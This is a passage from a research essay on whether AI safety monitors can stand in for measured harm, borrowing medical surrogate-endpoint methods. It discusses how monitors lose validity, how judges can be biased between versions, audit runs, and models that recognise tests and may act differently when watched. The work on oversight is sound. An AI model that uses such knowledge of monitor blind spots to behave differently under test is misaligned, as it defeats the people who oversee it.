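| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

The threshold also depends on how precise the new measurement is. At an R-squared of 0.6, halving the measurement's standard error lowers the threshold to 2.36 points, and doubling it raises the threshold to 5.18.

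For a monitor, shipping would mean accepting a new version as safer because the monitor's flags fell by more than the threshold, and testing would mean measuring harm. The rule limits how often a shipped change fails to reduce harm. It doesn't account for how much harm a wrong decision does, so a developer who fears a rare, large increase in harm needs a separate limit on such increases.

Doctors can state the same threshold in units they already use. Lassere and colleagues fitted a line to their 18 trials, with a band showing where a new trial would probably fall. The lower edge of the band rose above zero benefit at a reduction of 7.1 mm Hg in systolic pressure, or 2.4 in diastolic. Adler and colleagues found that a fall of only 5 mm Hg cuts strokes by 13%. The two results are compatible, because an effect that is clear on average across many trials may not appear in a single new trial.

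Schultzberg's thresholds assume that the developer knows the relation exactly. A rule based on an estimated relation is less reliable. With a risk target of 5%, simulated rules exceeded the target in 20% of histories with 100 changes and in 6% of histories with 400. The rule also assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution. In the simulations, skewed or heavy-tailed effects did little harm, but a hidden mixture of two kinds of change did a lot. When one change in five came from a second group with a weaker relation, 26% of the shipped changes failed to improve the outcome, against a target of 10%, even though the estimated R-squared was nearly right. The rule also assumes that the relation is a straight line. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, replace the line with flexible curves that can differ between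 studies. They then simulate the new study many times and count how often the treatment turns out to be harmful.

### Predicting changes left out of the estimate

A good fit to past changes could be luck, so the relation also has to predict the effects of changes that were not used to estimate it. The developer leaves out one change, estimates the relation from the others, uses it to predict the fall in harm from the omitted change, and repeats this for every change. The measured falls should scatter around a line through zero with a slope of 1 when plotted against the predictions. Changes that share a training run or a base model should be left out together, because otherwise the estimate would rely partly on changes closely related to the one being predicted.

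The measured outcome of the left-out change is also noisy. In the support example, the prediction of 0.19 points therefore needs a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.9, so a measured result of −0.3 would be consistent with the prediction.

The predictions should also beat a forecast that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues made this comparison for GPT-5.4, fixing their predictions before seeing the outcomes. Their simulation came closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate did in only 11 of 20 categories of misbehaviour, and it was no better on average. Among categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in 8 of 11. A relation between flags and harm could also appear accurate just because most changes have little effect.

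Schultzberg tried the full method on the Upworthy Research Archive, a public collection of experiments in which a news site showed readers different headlines for the same article. The "system changes" were 183 new headlines. The score was GPT-4o-mini's rating of how clearly the headline conveyed what readers would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, so noise would have reduced the observed R-squared by only about a third, to 68% of its true value. After correction for this noise, the R-squared was 0.023. The rule required a gain of 134 points to ship a headline with a 10% risk, but the scale had only 100 points, so every change went to a live experiment.

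That result doesn't mean such scores are generally useless, because the rating measured clarity while the outcome measured clicks, and a headline that gives everything away may well attract fewer clicks. The 183 changes also mixed ten kinds of edit, with too few of each to judge separately. But the example shows that precise measurements can be almost unrelated, and that the rule then defaults to testing.

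After a result like this, a developer might build a better score by fitting a model that predicts harm from many features of a run. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) warns that a score built this way can pick up common causes of the features and the outcome. For an agent, the model might learn to recognise risky tasks, but changing the system doesn't change the tasks. The new score would need its own trial-level test on system changes not used to build it.

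### When the judge treats the versions differently

More runs reduce noise, but they can't correct a judge whose accuracy differs between the versions. In Schultzberg's example, a language-model judge approves 90% of good replies and 5% of bad ones. Replies are good 63% of the time in the old version and 65% in the new one, a true gain of 2 points. Now suppose the judge approves only 87% of the new version's good replies, perhaps because it is less accurate on their style. The approval rates are

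old version: (0.63 × 0.90) + (0.37 × 0.05) = 58.55%

new version: (0.65 × 0.87) + (0.35 × 0.05) = 58.30%.

The true gain of 2 points now appears as a loss of 0.25 points, and extra runs would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. If the developer knew only that the judge's error rates might differ by up to 3 points between versions, the true effect could be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

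When harm is rare, a difference in the judge's false-alarm rate between versions distorts the comparison more than an equal difference in its detection rate. Suppose that harm falls from 1% of runs in the old version to 0.5% in the new one, and that the judge detects 90% of it in both. If the judge wrongly reports harm in 0.5% of the old version's harmless runs and 1% of the new version's, measured harm rises from 1.395% to 1.445% even though actual harm has halved.

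*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a probe whose AUROC changed by only about 0.003 after an update to the underlying model. But at a threshold set for 1% false alarms, its false-alarm rate rose more than fivefold.

If the monitor's accuracy differs between versions, the trial-level test should reveal it, because the change in flags won't match the change in harm. But the measure of harm will be wrong if the outcome judge's accuracy differs. The worst case is when the monitor and the judge are built on similar language models, because both might miss the same harm in the new version. Flags and measured harm would then fall together while actual harm stayed the same.

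The remedy is to have people label some runs of each version and to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that a judge that stays in use periodically rescore a fixed set of expert-labelled cases. A change in those scores must come from the judge, because the cases haven't changed. Experts also have to review fresh cases, since the fixed set may no longer resemble current use.

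### How many runs rare harm requires

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level, a developer needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs of each version. Halving a harm rate of 1 in 100 takes about 4,700 runs per version to detect, and halving a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 470,000. In both cases the developer would expect about 47 harmful runs from the old version and 24 from the new one, so the number of harms matters more than the number of runs.

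Validation requires many changes, though not every change needs to have a statistically significant effect. Suppose that changes typically raise or lower harm by a quarter, and that we want half of the variance in their measured effects to be real rather than noise, as it is for the outcome in Schultzberg's example.

| Old version's harm rate | Runs per version to detect a halving | Runs per version for validation | Total runs for 50 changes |
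|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,700 | 3,200 | 320,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 32,000 | 3.2 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 | 320,000 | 32 million |

Rates as low as those in the lower rows occur in practice. Using automated graders, Williams and colleagues found harassment in 63 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies and disallowed content about self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000. Detecting a halving of the self-harm rate would take about 1.3 million replies from each version.

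A smaller test that finds no harm may prove little. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that safety tests are informative, but that how much evidence a clean result provides depends on the harm rate. If 1% of answers were harmful, 520 prompts would produce no harmful answers only 0.5% of the time. If 1 in 10,000 were harmful, the same number of prompts would produce none 95% of the time.

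A developer can reduce the number of runs needed by choosing tasks on which harm is common. If 1% of tasks cause nearly all the harm, and 1 in 100 runs of those tasks is harmful, testing only those tasks cuts the number of runs a hundredfold. But the relation between the monitor's verdict and harm may differ on other tasks. A change that caused harm in 1 in 10,000 runs of those other tasks would roughly double total harm, and the test would miss it.

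Williams and colleagues compared two ways of forecasting changes in the rate of disallowed content across three model releases. One forecast used difficult prompts, which had previously led models to misbehave, and the other used ordinary conversations. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast from difficult prompts got the direction right 7 times and the forecast from ordinary conversations 12 times. Three of the six failures with difficult prompts concerned extremist content, where the prompts had produced no violations from any version and so gave no predicted direction. Excluding these, the difficult prompts gave the right direction in 7 of 10 cases, but ten cases are too few to be conclusive. For very rare harms, Williams and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the developer samples risky conversations more often and corrects for this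 in the estimate. This works only if the sample still includes some ordinary tasks.

Another option is to count a milder outcome, such as an agent sending personal data to the wrong colleague instead of outside the company. This adds a second surrogate, because the developer has to assume that changes which reduce the mild outcome also reduce the severe one. For example, the trial-level R-squared might be 0.8 between flags and the mild outcome and 0.5 between the mild and severe outcomes. If flags are related to the severe outcome only through the mild one, the R-squared between flags and the severe outcome is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The developer can't check the 0.5 without severe outcomes to count.

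Pooling several kinds of harm also gives larger numbers, but the kinds may move in opposite directions. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, hateful content fell from 38.0 to 17.8 per 100,000 replies, while disallowed sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7. The total rose by 17%, which describes neither. Pooling works better for harms with a common cause, such as different ways of leaking the same customer records. (Pooling different classes of system change can even create a relation that exists in none of them.)

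In practice, a developer could validate a monitor for harms that occur in about 1 in 100 runs of a well-chosen set of tasks. For catastrophic harms, validation would depend on assumptions about how milder or staged failures relate to real catastrophes.

### Are there enough comparable changes?

Baker and Kramer objected to the trial-level method because medicine rarely has enough trials. Lassere and colleagues had 18, and the breast cancer analysis of complete response had 12. AI developers can produce changes with far less effort. Most of Cao and colleagues' 138 versions took 200 training steps on 1,600 examples, and a developer could write a hundred prompts in a day.

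A hundred changes may provide much less information than a hundred independent trials. If a developer saves m checkpoints (copies of the model at different stages) from each training run, and their effects have a correlation of r within a run, n checkpoints provide about as much information as n / [1 + (m − 1)r] independent changes. With ten checkpoints from each of ten runs and a correlation of 0.8, the hundred checkpoints provide about as much information as 12 independent changes.

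The relation between a monitor's verdict and safety may also differ between checkpoints and finished versions. In the training runs that weakened refusals, the separation of Cao and colleagues' probe, measured just before the answer, had halved by step 25 of 200 and fell only a little further by the end. Harmful compliance had risen by 9 points at step 25 and by 22 points at the end. Comparing step 25 with the end would therefore show a clear increase in harm with hardly any change in the probe's separation.

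A score computed from a model's weights shows a similar contrast. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), this score tracked the success rate of attacks across checkpoints with an R-squared of 0.80 for Llama and 0.72 for Qwen. When the researchers followed single training trajectories, the median rank correlation was only 0.52, and 14 of 60 trajectories showed no positive relation. (The score doesn't read runs, so it isn't an early monitor.)

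Changes that are easy to make may also be unrepresentative. A hundred rewordings of one prompt might barely affect harm, so the measured differences would be mostly noise. Deliberately damaging a model produces larger differences, which can raise the R-squared without making predictions more accurate. Suppose the R-squared is 0.3 among ordinary changes. The developer then adds an equal number of changes whose effects on flags have four times the standard deviation, with the same average, slope and scatter around the line. The R-squared for the whole set rises to about 0.78, but predictions for ordinary changes are no more precise than before. Developers should therefore report the slope and the scatter as well as the R-squared.

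A developer could make a hundred easy changes to a model, estimate from them how changes in the monitor's verdict relate to changes in harm, and then use that estimate to predict how harm changed in the last few releases. Real releases are too few and too varied to produce the estimate, but they are a good way to test it. A few correct predictions would prove little, while predicting the wrong direction for a release where harm clearly changed would be a strong reason to keep measuring harm directly.

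## How far does a validation carry over to new systems and conditions?

The relation between a monitor's flags and harm may hold only for scores taken at one moment in the run, for one class of system changes and in one setting. In medicine, some surrogates with an R-squared close to 1 lost much of their apparent value when researchers added newer trials.

### When to take the reading

Chronic kidney disease can take 10 to 20 years to end in dialysis or a transplant, so researchers use an earlier endpoint, the *slope* of the glomerular filtration rate (GFR). The GFR is roughly how much blood the kidneys filter each minute, and its slope is how much it changes per year. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) reviews 66 trials in which a treatment's effect on the slope over three years predicted its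 effect on kidney failure with an R-squared of 0.97. An earlier analysis of 47 trials, summarised in *Guidelines for clinical evaluation of chronic kidney disease in early stages* (Sugawara, Kanda and colleagues, 2024), gave the same R-squared for three years and lower values for one or two years.

Short slopes use few measurements, so temporary fluctuations distort them. Some drugs also have an immediate effect on GFR that is the opposite of their long-term effect. SGLT2 inhibitors are diabetes drugs that also protect the kidneys. *Renal Protection with SGLT2 Inhibitors* describes a typical early drop in GFR of about 5 ml per minute, which is largest after one or two weeks and recovers over three to nine months. GFR then falls more slowly than in patients who don't take the drug. In a trial of canagliflozin, one of these drugs, the rate of kidney failure was 32% lower than on placebo. The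 early drop initially obscured this benefit, and it still can. *Renoprotective effects and safety of sodium–glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors* pooled short- and medium-term results and found no significant effect on GFR, which it attributes to the timing of the measurements.

A simplified example shows how the conclusion can reverse. Suppose GFR falls by 4.5 ml per minute each year without a drug. With the drug, it falls by 3 ml per minute immediately and then by 2 each year.

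| Time since the start | Total fall without the drug | Total fall with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 1 year | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 years | 13.5 | 9.0 |

The drug looks harmful in any trial that ends before about 14 months. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the slope from month three, but that leaves out the initial loss. The drug then appears to save 2.5 ml a year, compared with 1.5 ml a year over the full three years. A drug that permanently destroyed kidney tissue in its first weeks would also look better than it is, for the same reason.

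In the 47 trials, the slope from month three had an R-squared of 0.96 (0.63 to 1.00). In the 66 trials, its R-squared fell to 0.55 (0.25 to 0.77), while that of the three-year slope from the start of treatment stayed at 0.97. The larger analysis included newer drugs such as SGLT2 inhibitors, which may explain part of the fall. However, the two intervals for the slope from month three overlap.

These figures also depend on how the outcome is defined. The main outcome included both kidney failure and a doubling of creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, so it partly overlapped with the surrogate. With a stricter outcome (dialysis, a transplant or a GFR below 15), R-squared was 0.92 for the three-year slope and 0.87 for the slope from month three.

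A system change can produce an early improvement that later disappears. Suppose a new prompt tells an agent to write a plan before it uses any tool. The old version usually opened customer records at step two, and the new one opens them at step five. A monitor that reads only the first three steps will score the new version as much safer, even if both versions do the same things with the records. The developer could instead score each run at a fixed event, such as just before the first external message. But runs that never reach that event would have no score, and a system change may affect which runs reach it.

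### Harm before the reading

Reading the monitor later in a run avoids some temporary effects, but by then some runs will already have ended in harm. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 runs leak data under both versions of an agent. In the old version, 20 of the leaks happen before step six, and in the new version 60 do. Among the runs that reach step six without a leak, 80 of 980 (8.2%) will leak in the old version and 40 of 940 (4.3%) in the new one. A monitor read at step six would therefore make the new version look about twice as safe, even if it estimated these risks perfectly.

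The simplest remedy is to give every run that has already caused harm the highest possible score. That restores the tie in this example, but it also includes part of the outcome in the surrogate, as disease-free survival does by counting deaths. A high R-squared may then be due in large part to the early harms and be little evidence of how well the monitor predicts later ones.

Agniel and Parast (2024), in *Robust Evaluation of Longitudinal Surrogate Markers with Censored Data*, deal with early events in a different way. Their method is for surrogates that researchers measure repeatedly up to a time t₀. Let Δ be the treatment's effect on the share of people who are still free of the event at a later time t, and let Δ_S be the effect that would remain if both groups had the same history of readings. The proportion explained then has the same form as for a single surrogate:

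R = 1 − Δ_S/Δ.

With a single reading, a person's chance of staying free of the event is the chance of reaching the measurement without it, multiplied by the chance of staying free afterwards given the reading. The first chance doesn't depend on the reading, so any effect on events before the reading remains in Δ_S and counts as unexplained. With several readings, the calculation is repeated for each interval among the people still free of the event, so earlier readings can explain events that happen before later ones. A monitor that scores every step also produces repeated readings of this kind.

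Agniel and Parast applied the method to a trial of a lifestyle programme for 2,054 people at high risk of diabetes. Fasting blood sugar, measured every six months for three years, was the surrogate for developing diabetes within four years. The programme lowered the share who developed diabetes by 15.5 percentage points, and 3.6 points remained after accounting for blood sugar. The readings explained 77% of the effect, with a confidence interval from 39% to 114%. A second way of estimating this share gave 61%. Agniel and Parast judged this probably too weak for a surrogate, even though doctors diagnosed diabetes partly from fasting blood sugar.

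They also suggest choosing t₀ by setting the latest acceptable time, then picking the earliest time at which R is almost as high as it is at that latest time. A developer could choose a prefix length the same way, as in this invented example.

| Steps read | Share of the effect explained | Harms that have not yet happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 95% |
| 6 | 0.70 | 80% |
| 9 | 0.76 | 45% |
| 12 | 0.78 | 15% |

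If the developer will accept a loss of up to 0.1 compared with twelve steps, the rule selects six. But if the intervals were as wide as those in the diabetes trial, differences of 0.1 could easily be due to chance. The developer should also test the chosen length on system changes that were not used to choose it, because the length that scores best among several will often do so partly by chance.

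The right prefix length depends on what the score is for. When a developer compares two versions in a sandbox, reading twelve steps instead of six only takes more computing time, so there is little reason to accept the weaker surrogate from six steps. When the monitor has to stop live runs, waiting until step twelve would let 85% of the harms happen. A developer may therefore need two prefix lengths for the same monitor, each validated separately.

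### When later safeguards change

The link between surrogate and outcome also depends on what happens after the surrogate is measured. The clearest case is advanced colorectal cancer. Buyse, Saad and colleagues report an R-squared of 0.98 (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.00) for progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) in the ten earlier trials, when fluorouracil-based drugs were the only treatment available after progression. In the 22 later trials, it fell to 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68).

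The intervals don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A treatment's effect on the outcome can be split into a part that follows the surrogate and a part that doesn't. The ratio of the second part's variance to the first's rose from about 2% to about 117%. Better drugs after progression could have caused this rise by making survival depend more on what patients receive next. The ratio would also rise if the newer trials compared treatments that differed less in their effect on progression.

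A company can weaken its own monitor in the same way by adding a safeguard. Suppose that 40% of flagged runs and 2% of unflagged runs leak customer data. A new prompt that cuts flags from 20% to 10% of runs then lowers leaks from 9.6% to 5.8% of runs, a fall of 3.8 points. The company later installs a filter on outgoing email that blocks 90% of the leaks in flagged runs, which mostly contain raw records, but none in unflagged runs, where the agent has paraphrased the records. The same fall in flags now lowers leaks from 2.4% to 2.2%, or only 0.2 points. If the company relied on the earlier relation between flags and leaks, it would expect 19 times the actual benefit, even though neither the monitor nor the prompt had changed.

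Buyse, Saad and colleagues think that markers doctors measure repeatedly, such as tumour DNA in the blood, may be especially prone to this problem, because each measurement can prompt a change of treatment. An AI monitor that can trigger a response at every step creates even more opportunities to intervene.

### Mixing classes of change

Cholesterol predicts the benefit of statins but not the effect of hormone therapy. Taylor and colleagues note that it seems to predict less well for fibrates, another class of drugs that lower blood fats. They describe a framework that agencies use to decide whether a health system should pay for a drug. Under this framework, evidence counts as the highest level only if it comes from the same disease, stage of treatment, class of drug and comparison treatment. For a monitor, the equivalent would be evidence from the same kind of agent, change and baseline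 version.

Developers may be tempted to pool different classes to get enough data. Schultzberg shows that this can create a strong relation out of nothing. Take two equally common classes, say model replacements and prompt edits. Within each, the fall in flags and the fall in harm each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. But model replacements lower both by an average of 3 points, and prompt edits raise both by an average of 3 points. Pooling the classes adds 3² = 9 to each variance and makes the covariance 9, so

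R² = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81.

This relation comes entirely from the difference between the two averages. It does not help a developer choose between two prompt edits, because the edit that lowers flags more is no more likely to lower harm. A benchmark comparison of very different models has the same weakness when developers use it to judge small changes to one product.

In a less extreme simulation by Schultzberg, the R-squared was 0.72 for prompt edits and 0.02 for model replacements. Pooling them gave 0.27, which doesn't describe either type of change. A rule fitted to the pooled data, with a 5% limit on wrong decisions, approved 9.8% of model replacements, and 10.6% of the approved replacements failed to improve the outcome. A rule fitted only to model replacements required a gain of 13.5 points and sent every replacement to a live experiment.

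To guard against this, Schultzberg suggests checking whether the slope is the same in each class. But narrow classes again leave too little data. If a class has only 20 changes and the monitor is unrelated to the outcome, R-squared will still exceed 0.2 about one time in twenty by chance. A developer who divides changes into enough classes is therefore likely to find one in which the monitor appears to work.

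### New models and recognised tests

Even if the relative benefit of a change carries over to a new setting, the absolute benefit may not. Sugawara and colleagues describe predictions for two groups of kidney patients in whom treatment slows the yearly fall in GFR by the same 0.75 ml per minute. In the group whose GFR was falling by 5 ml per minute a year, treatment lowers the predicted five-year risk of kidney failure from 8.3% to 6.7%. In the group whose GFR was falling by 1, it lowers the risk from 0.58% to 0.45%. The relative reductions are similar, but the absolute reduction is twelve times larger in the first group. A relation that a developer estimates in percentage points on difficult tasks can therefore greatly overstate the benefit on ordinary ones.

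A new model generation may change the relation. The new model may write shorter notes, call tools in a different order or cause harm by a route that earlier models never took. Accuracy on single runs can fall sharply on unfamiliar material, as TACIT's did on benchmarks left out of its training, and the relation across changes can also shift.

Hsiao and Parast point out that researchers already know whether the surrogate paradox occurred in past trials, because they measured both endpoints. They need to estimate the probability that it will occur in the next trial. Hsiao and Parast's method uses the past trials to estimate how much the curve linking surrogate to outcome varies. With only one past trial, researchers would have to guess that amount. The method also assumes that the next trial's curve comes from the same family as the earlier ones. If three model generations wrote out their reasoning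 and the fourth does not, the variation among the first three is a poor guide to the fourth.

Models may also recognise when developers are testing them, as GPT-5.2 did when Williams and colleagues asked it to tell tests from real use. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, but if it does, a validation based on test runs covers only how flags relate to harm when the model suspects a test.

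Comparing runs in which the model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't may not show whether suspicion changes its behaviour. If a model suspected a test in 95% of 5,000 runs, only 250 runs without suspicion would remain, and at a harm rate of 1% two or three of those would be harmful. The two groups might also involve different kinds of task, which could explain any difference in behaviour.

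Comparing flag rates is an easier check, because the developer doesn't need to know any outcomes. If a new prompt halves the flag rate in the sandbox but leaves it unchanged in live use, the sandbox result hasn't carried over. If the rate falls equally in both, the comparison is less informative, because the model could be causing harm in live use that the monitor doesn't flag.

Training a system on a monitor's score can also break the score's link with outcomes.

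### Missing outcomes

Developers would notice all these shifts more easily if they kept measuring harm, but relying on a monitor removes many of the measurements. Once the software stops every flagged run, nobody learns how those runs would have ended, so the share of correct flags could fall from 50% to 5% without the drop appearing in the records.

Computer scientists call this problem *selective labels*, because a decision determines which outcomes are observed. It is worst when people base that decision on information that nobody records. Suppose engineers review the flagged runs and stop those that seem most dangerous. The runs they let continue will be safer than the stopped runs with the same score, so their outcomes will make the monitor's flags look less accurate than they are.

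A fixed threshold avoids that bias, since the score alone determines which runs are stopped. But the developer never sees how runs above the threshold would have turned out. A developer might find harm in 1% of runs that score 0.2, 2% of those that score 0.3 and 4% of those that score 0.4, and guess that the rate keeps doubling, but can't check that guess without outcomes for higher scores.

The same problem arises when a company ships system changes based on their scores. Under Schultzberg's rule, the company measures outcomes only for changes that score between the two thresholds. Schultzberg proves that any data on those changes are compatible with any failure rate, from 0 to 100%, among the changes shipped based on their scores.

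A simulation shows that a failure could go unnoticed for a long time. In each period the company considers 150 changes and ships about 19. From the seventh period on, once a change's true gain on the score exceeds 2 points, any further gain makes the change less useful, as might happen if developers had learned to please the judge instead of the customers. The share of shipped changes that fail to improve the outcome rises to 31%, although the rule was supposed to keep it to at most 10%. A statistical check on the changes that still went to live experiments detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulated histories.

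### Audit runs

The remedy is to choose some cases at random, ignore the monitor's result and measure the outcome directly. Schultzberg's simulated company did this by running live experiments on 40% of the changes it would otherwise have shipped on their scores alone. These audits detected the problem in 96% of histories, typically after three and a half periods. When the company then went back to testing every change, the number of useless or harmful changes shipped after the break fell from 59 to 23 per history. It was 31 when the company used the audits only to keep re-estimating the relation.

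Detection in three and a half periods corresponds to about 27 audited changes. A developer that releases one change a month would need more than two years to audit that many, even if it audited every release. For such a developer, measuring harm for every change makes more sense than auditing a sample.

Single runs are far more plentiful. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 runs were harmful. The monitor flagged 1,263 runs, including 95 of the harmful ones, and missed the other 5. If the developer let 200 randomly chosen flagged runs continue, about 15 would turn out to be harmful. The developer could then estimate that between about 5% and 12% of flags are correct.

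Missed harms take much more work to find. Unflagged runs continue whether or not they are audited, so auditing them creates no new danger, but someone has to find out how each one ended, since a leak can go unnoticed. Finding ten missed harms would take about 17,000 audits. The developer can reduce this number by auditing a larger share of the runs that score just below the threshold, then dividing each result by its chance of selection to correct for the uneven sampling. If the developer audits half of those runs and 1% of the lower-scoring ones, a harm in the first group counts as 2 and a harm in the second as 100. One low-scoring harm can then change the estimate substantially. Leaving out the low-scoring runs would make the estimate steadier, but it would exclude the harmful runs that the monitor scored lowest.

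### When a live audit is too dangerous

Auditing a flagged run means letting it continue, even though it may cause harm. If the harm would be grave, the developer can instead stop the live run, copy its state into a sandbox, and let the agent continue there. The developer can repeat the continuation twenty times to estimate how likely harm was, whereas a live audit would show only one outcome.

A sandbox is a good replacement for real use when the harm is an action the agent takes, such as sending a file, deleting a database or making a payment, because recording the attempt is enough. It works poorly when the harm depends on how other people respond. A simulated customer may not follow bad medical advice as a real one would, and a simulated workplace has no colleague who would have noticed and corrected the mistake.

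Developers can test how well the sandbox matches live use on flagged runs where little is at stake. They would randomly assign each run to continue either live or in the sandbox, then compare the harm rates. With 1,000 runs in each group and harm in about 8% of them, the difference would have a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. A close match would support using the sandbox for similar runs with higher stakes, if it is equally realistic for them. That is hardest to assume for the gravest harms, because a sudden chance to publish thousands of medical records looks more like a test to an agent than ordinary work does.

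## How much evidence should be required before a monitor is relied on?

Medical agencies differ on how much evidence makes a surrogate acceptable. An agency that licenses drugs mainly needs to know that a drug works, while one that decides whether a health system should pay for it also needs to know how well it works. Payers have reason to be cautious about surrogates. Weir and Taylor cite a comparison of 185 trials in which treatment effects were, on average, 28% to 48% larger in trials with surrogate endpoints than in trials that measured outcomes patients care about.

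### Grading a surrogate

Agencies that advise payers widely accept the Ciani framework, which Taylor and colleagues describe. Its lowest level of evidence, level 3, requires only a plausible biological reason for the surrogate to predict the outcome. Level 2 requires individual-level surrogacy, and level 1 requires trial-level surrogacy, shown in randomised trials. Before CAST, the evidence for suppressing extra heartbeats had reached level 2, and the evidence for published monitors has not passed that level either.

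The framework doesn't specify how strong a correlation has to be. *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011), from IQWiG, the German institute for assessing treatments, proposes numerical limits for discussion. These limits apply to R, the correlation between treatment effects across trials.

| R across trials | R-squared | Verdict, if the validation study is highly reliable |
|---|---|---|
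| 0.85 or more | 0.72 or more | Valid surrogate |
| Between 0.7 and 0.85 | Between 0.49 and 0.72 | Unclear |
| 0.7 or less | 0.49 or less | Not a valid surrogate |

The correlation, R, counts as high only if the lower end of its confidence interval is at least 0.85. If the surrogate's validity is unclear, IQWiG would still accept proof of a drug's benefit when the whole 95% confidence interval for its effect on the surrogate lay above the surrogate threshold effect. If only the narrower 80% interval did, IQWiG would call the result an "indication". A poorly conducted validation study supports no conclusion, however high its correlation.

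Blood pressure shows how strict these limits are. Lassere and colleagues report an R-squared of 0.41 for systolic pressure, which corresponds to an R of 0.64, in the lowest band. Their R-squared of 0.64 for diastolic pressure corresponds to an R of 0.80, in the middle band. With only 18 trials, the estimates are uncertain enough that both measures would probably be rated "unclear". Lassere and colleagues graded systolic pressure B+ and diastolic pressure A under their own scheme, which also considers the seriousness of the outcome and the range of drugs tested. IQWiG acknowledges that there is no generally accepted threshold.

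US law describes the evidence required for a surrogate endpoint in words rather than numbers. FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* quotes the legal definition, which separates surrogates "known to predict clinical benefit" from those "reasonably likely" to do so. Surrogates in the first group, such as blood pressure, can support traditional approval. Those in the second, such as the removal of amyloid plaques from the brain in Alzheimer's disease, can support only accelerated approval. The FDA decides case by case whether to accept a surrogate, depending on the disease, the patients, the drug's mechanism and the treatments already available. If confirmatory trials fail to show the expected benefit, the FDA stops accepting the surrogate for that use.

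### Approval before confirmation

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 in response to the AIDS epidemic. A company can sell a drug for a serious condition based on its effect on a "reasonably likely" surrogate, but it must then run a *confirmatory trial* to show that patients benefit. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, report 278 such approvals between 1992 and 2021. Half of them became full approvals, after a median of 3.2 years.

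Confirmation often came late. In 2022, federal inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had fallen behind their original completion dates. A company that is already selling a drug has less reason to hurry, and patients who can get the drug from a doctor have less reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo. Congress changed the law late that year to let the FDA require that the trial be under way before approval and withdraw approvals faster. *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a draft FDA guidance, requires that patients already be enrolling, that the completion date be realistic, and that progress be good enough to expect the trial to finish on time. Companies also have to report progress about every 180 days.

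Withdrawals of cancer drugs had already sped up. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the average time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024.

### Bevacizumab for breast cancer

Bevacizumab (Avastin) slows the growth of the blood vessels that feed a tumour. In February 2008 the FDA gave it accelerated approval for use with the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel in breast cancer that had spread. *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits* (Vitry, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) describes the evidence and what followed.

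The approval relied on one trial, E2100, of 722 women. Bevacizumab lengthened median progression-free survival by 5.5 months but did not significantly lengthen overall survival. Doctors and patients knew who was taking it, which could have influenced judgements about whether a tumour had grown, and the investigators lost track of 34% of the patients. The treatment killed 1.7% of the women on bevacizumab and none of those on paclitaxel alone. The FDA's advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval. The FDA approved the drug anyway, on condition that its maker, Genentech, submit the results of two trials already in progress, according to the review *Blocking Tumoral Angiogenesis VEGF/VEGFR Pathway*.

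| Trial | Chemotherapy in both groups | Gain in median progression-free survival | Hazard ratio for death |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2100 | Paclitaxel | 5.5 months | 0.87 (0.72 to 1.05) |
| AVADO | Docetaxel | 0.9 months | 1.00 (0.76 to 1.32) |
| RIBBON-1, first part | A taxane or an anthracycline | 1.2 months | 1.11 (0.86 to 1.43) |
| RIBBON-1, second part | Capecitabine | 2.9 months | 0.88 (0.69 to 1.13) |

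Bevacizumab delayed the cancer's progression in every comparison, but by much less in the new trials. It did not clearly lengthen life or improve its quality in any of them. Across the three trials, 37% of women on bevacizumab had severe side effects, compared with 23% of the others.

The new trials used different chemotherapy, which might have explained the smaller gains. But a later trial, MERiDiAN, repeated the original combination and found a gain of only 2.2 months, according to *Antiangiogenic therapy in breast cancer*. Women on bevacizumab did about as well as in E2100, while the comparison group did much better than before. So the first estimate of the drug's effect on the surrogate was probably too high, whether or not the surrogate predicts survival. A developer can overestimate a fall in flags in the same way, especially after trying twenty prompts and keeping the one with the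 largest fall. Repeating the comparison on new runs takes little work, because it doesn't require anyone to establish final outcomes.

The advisers voted 12 to 1 in July 2010 to remove the approval. When the FDA began the withdrawal that December, about 17,000 women with breast cancer were taking the drug. Genentech contested the withdrawal, and the FDA received some 450 public comments, mostly from people who wanted to keep the drug. Some patients called themselves "super-responders", although the trials had found no way to tell who would respond. The approval ended in November 2011. In The ASCO Post's *FDA Announces Bevacizumab Decision*, the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, said that the delay in tumour growth did not justify the risk of life-threatening side effects.

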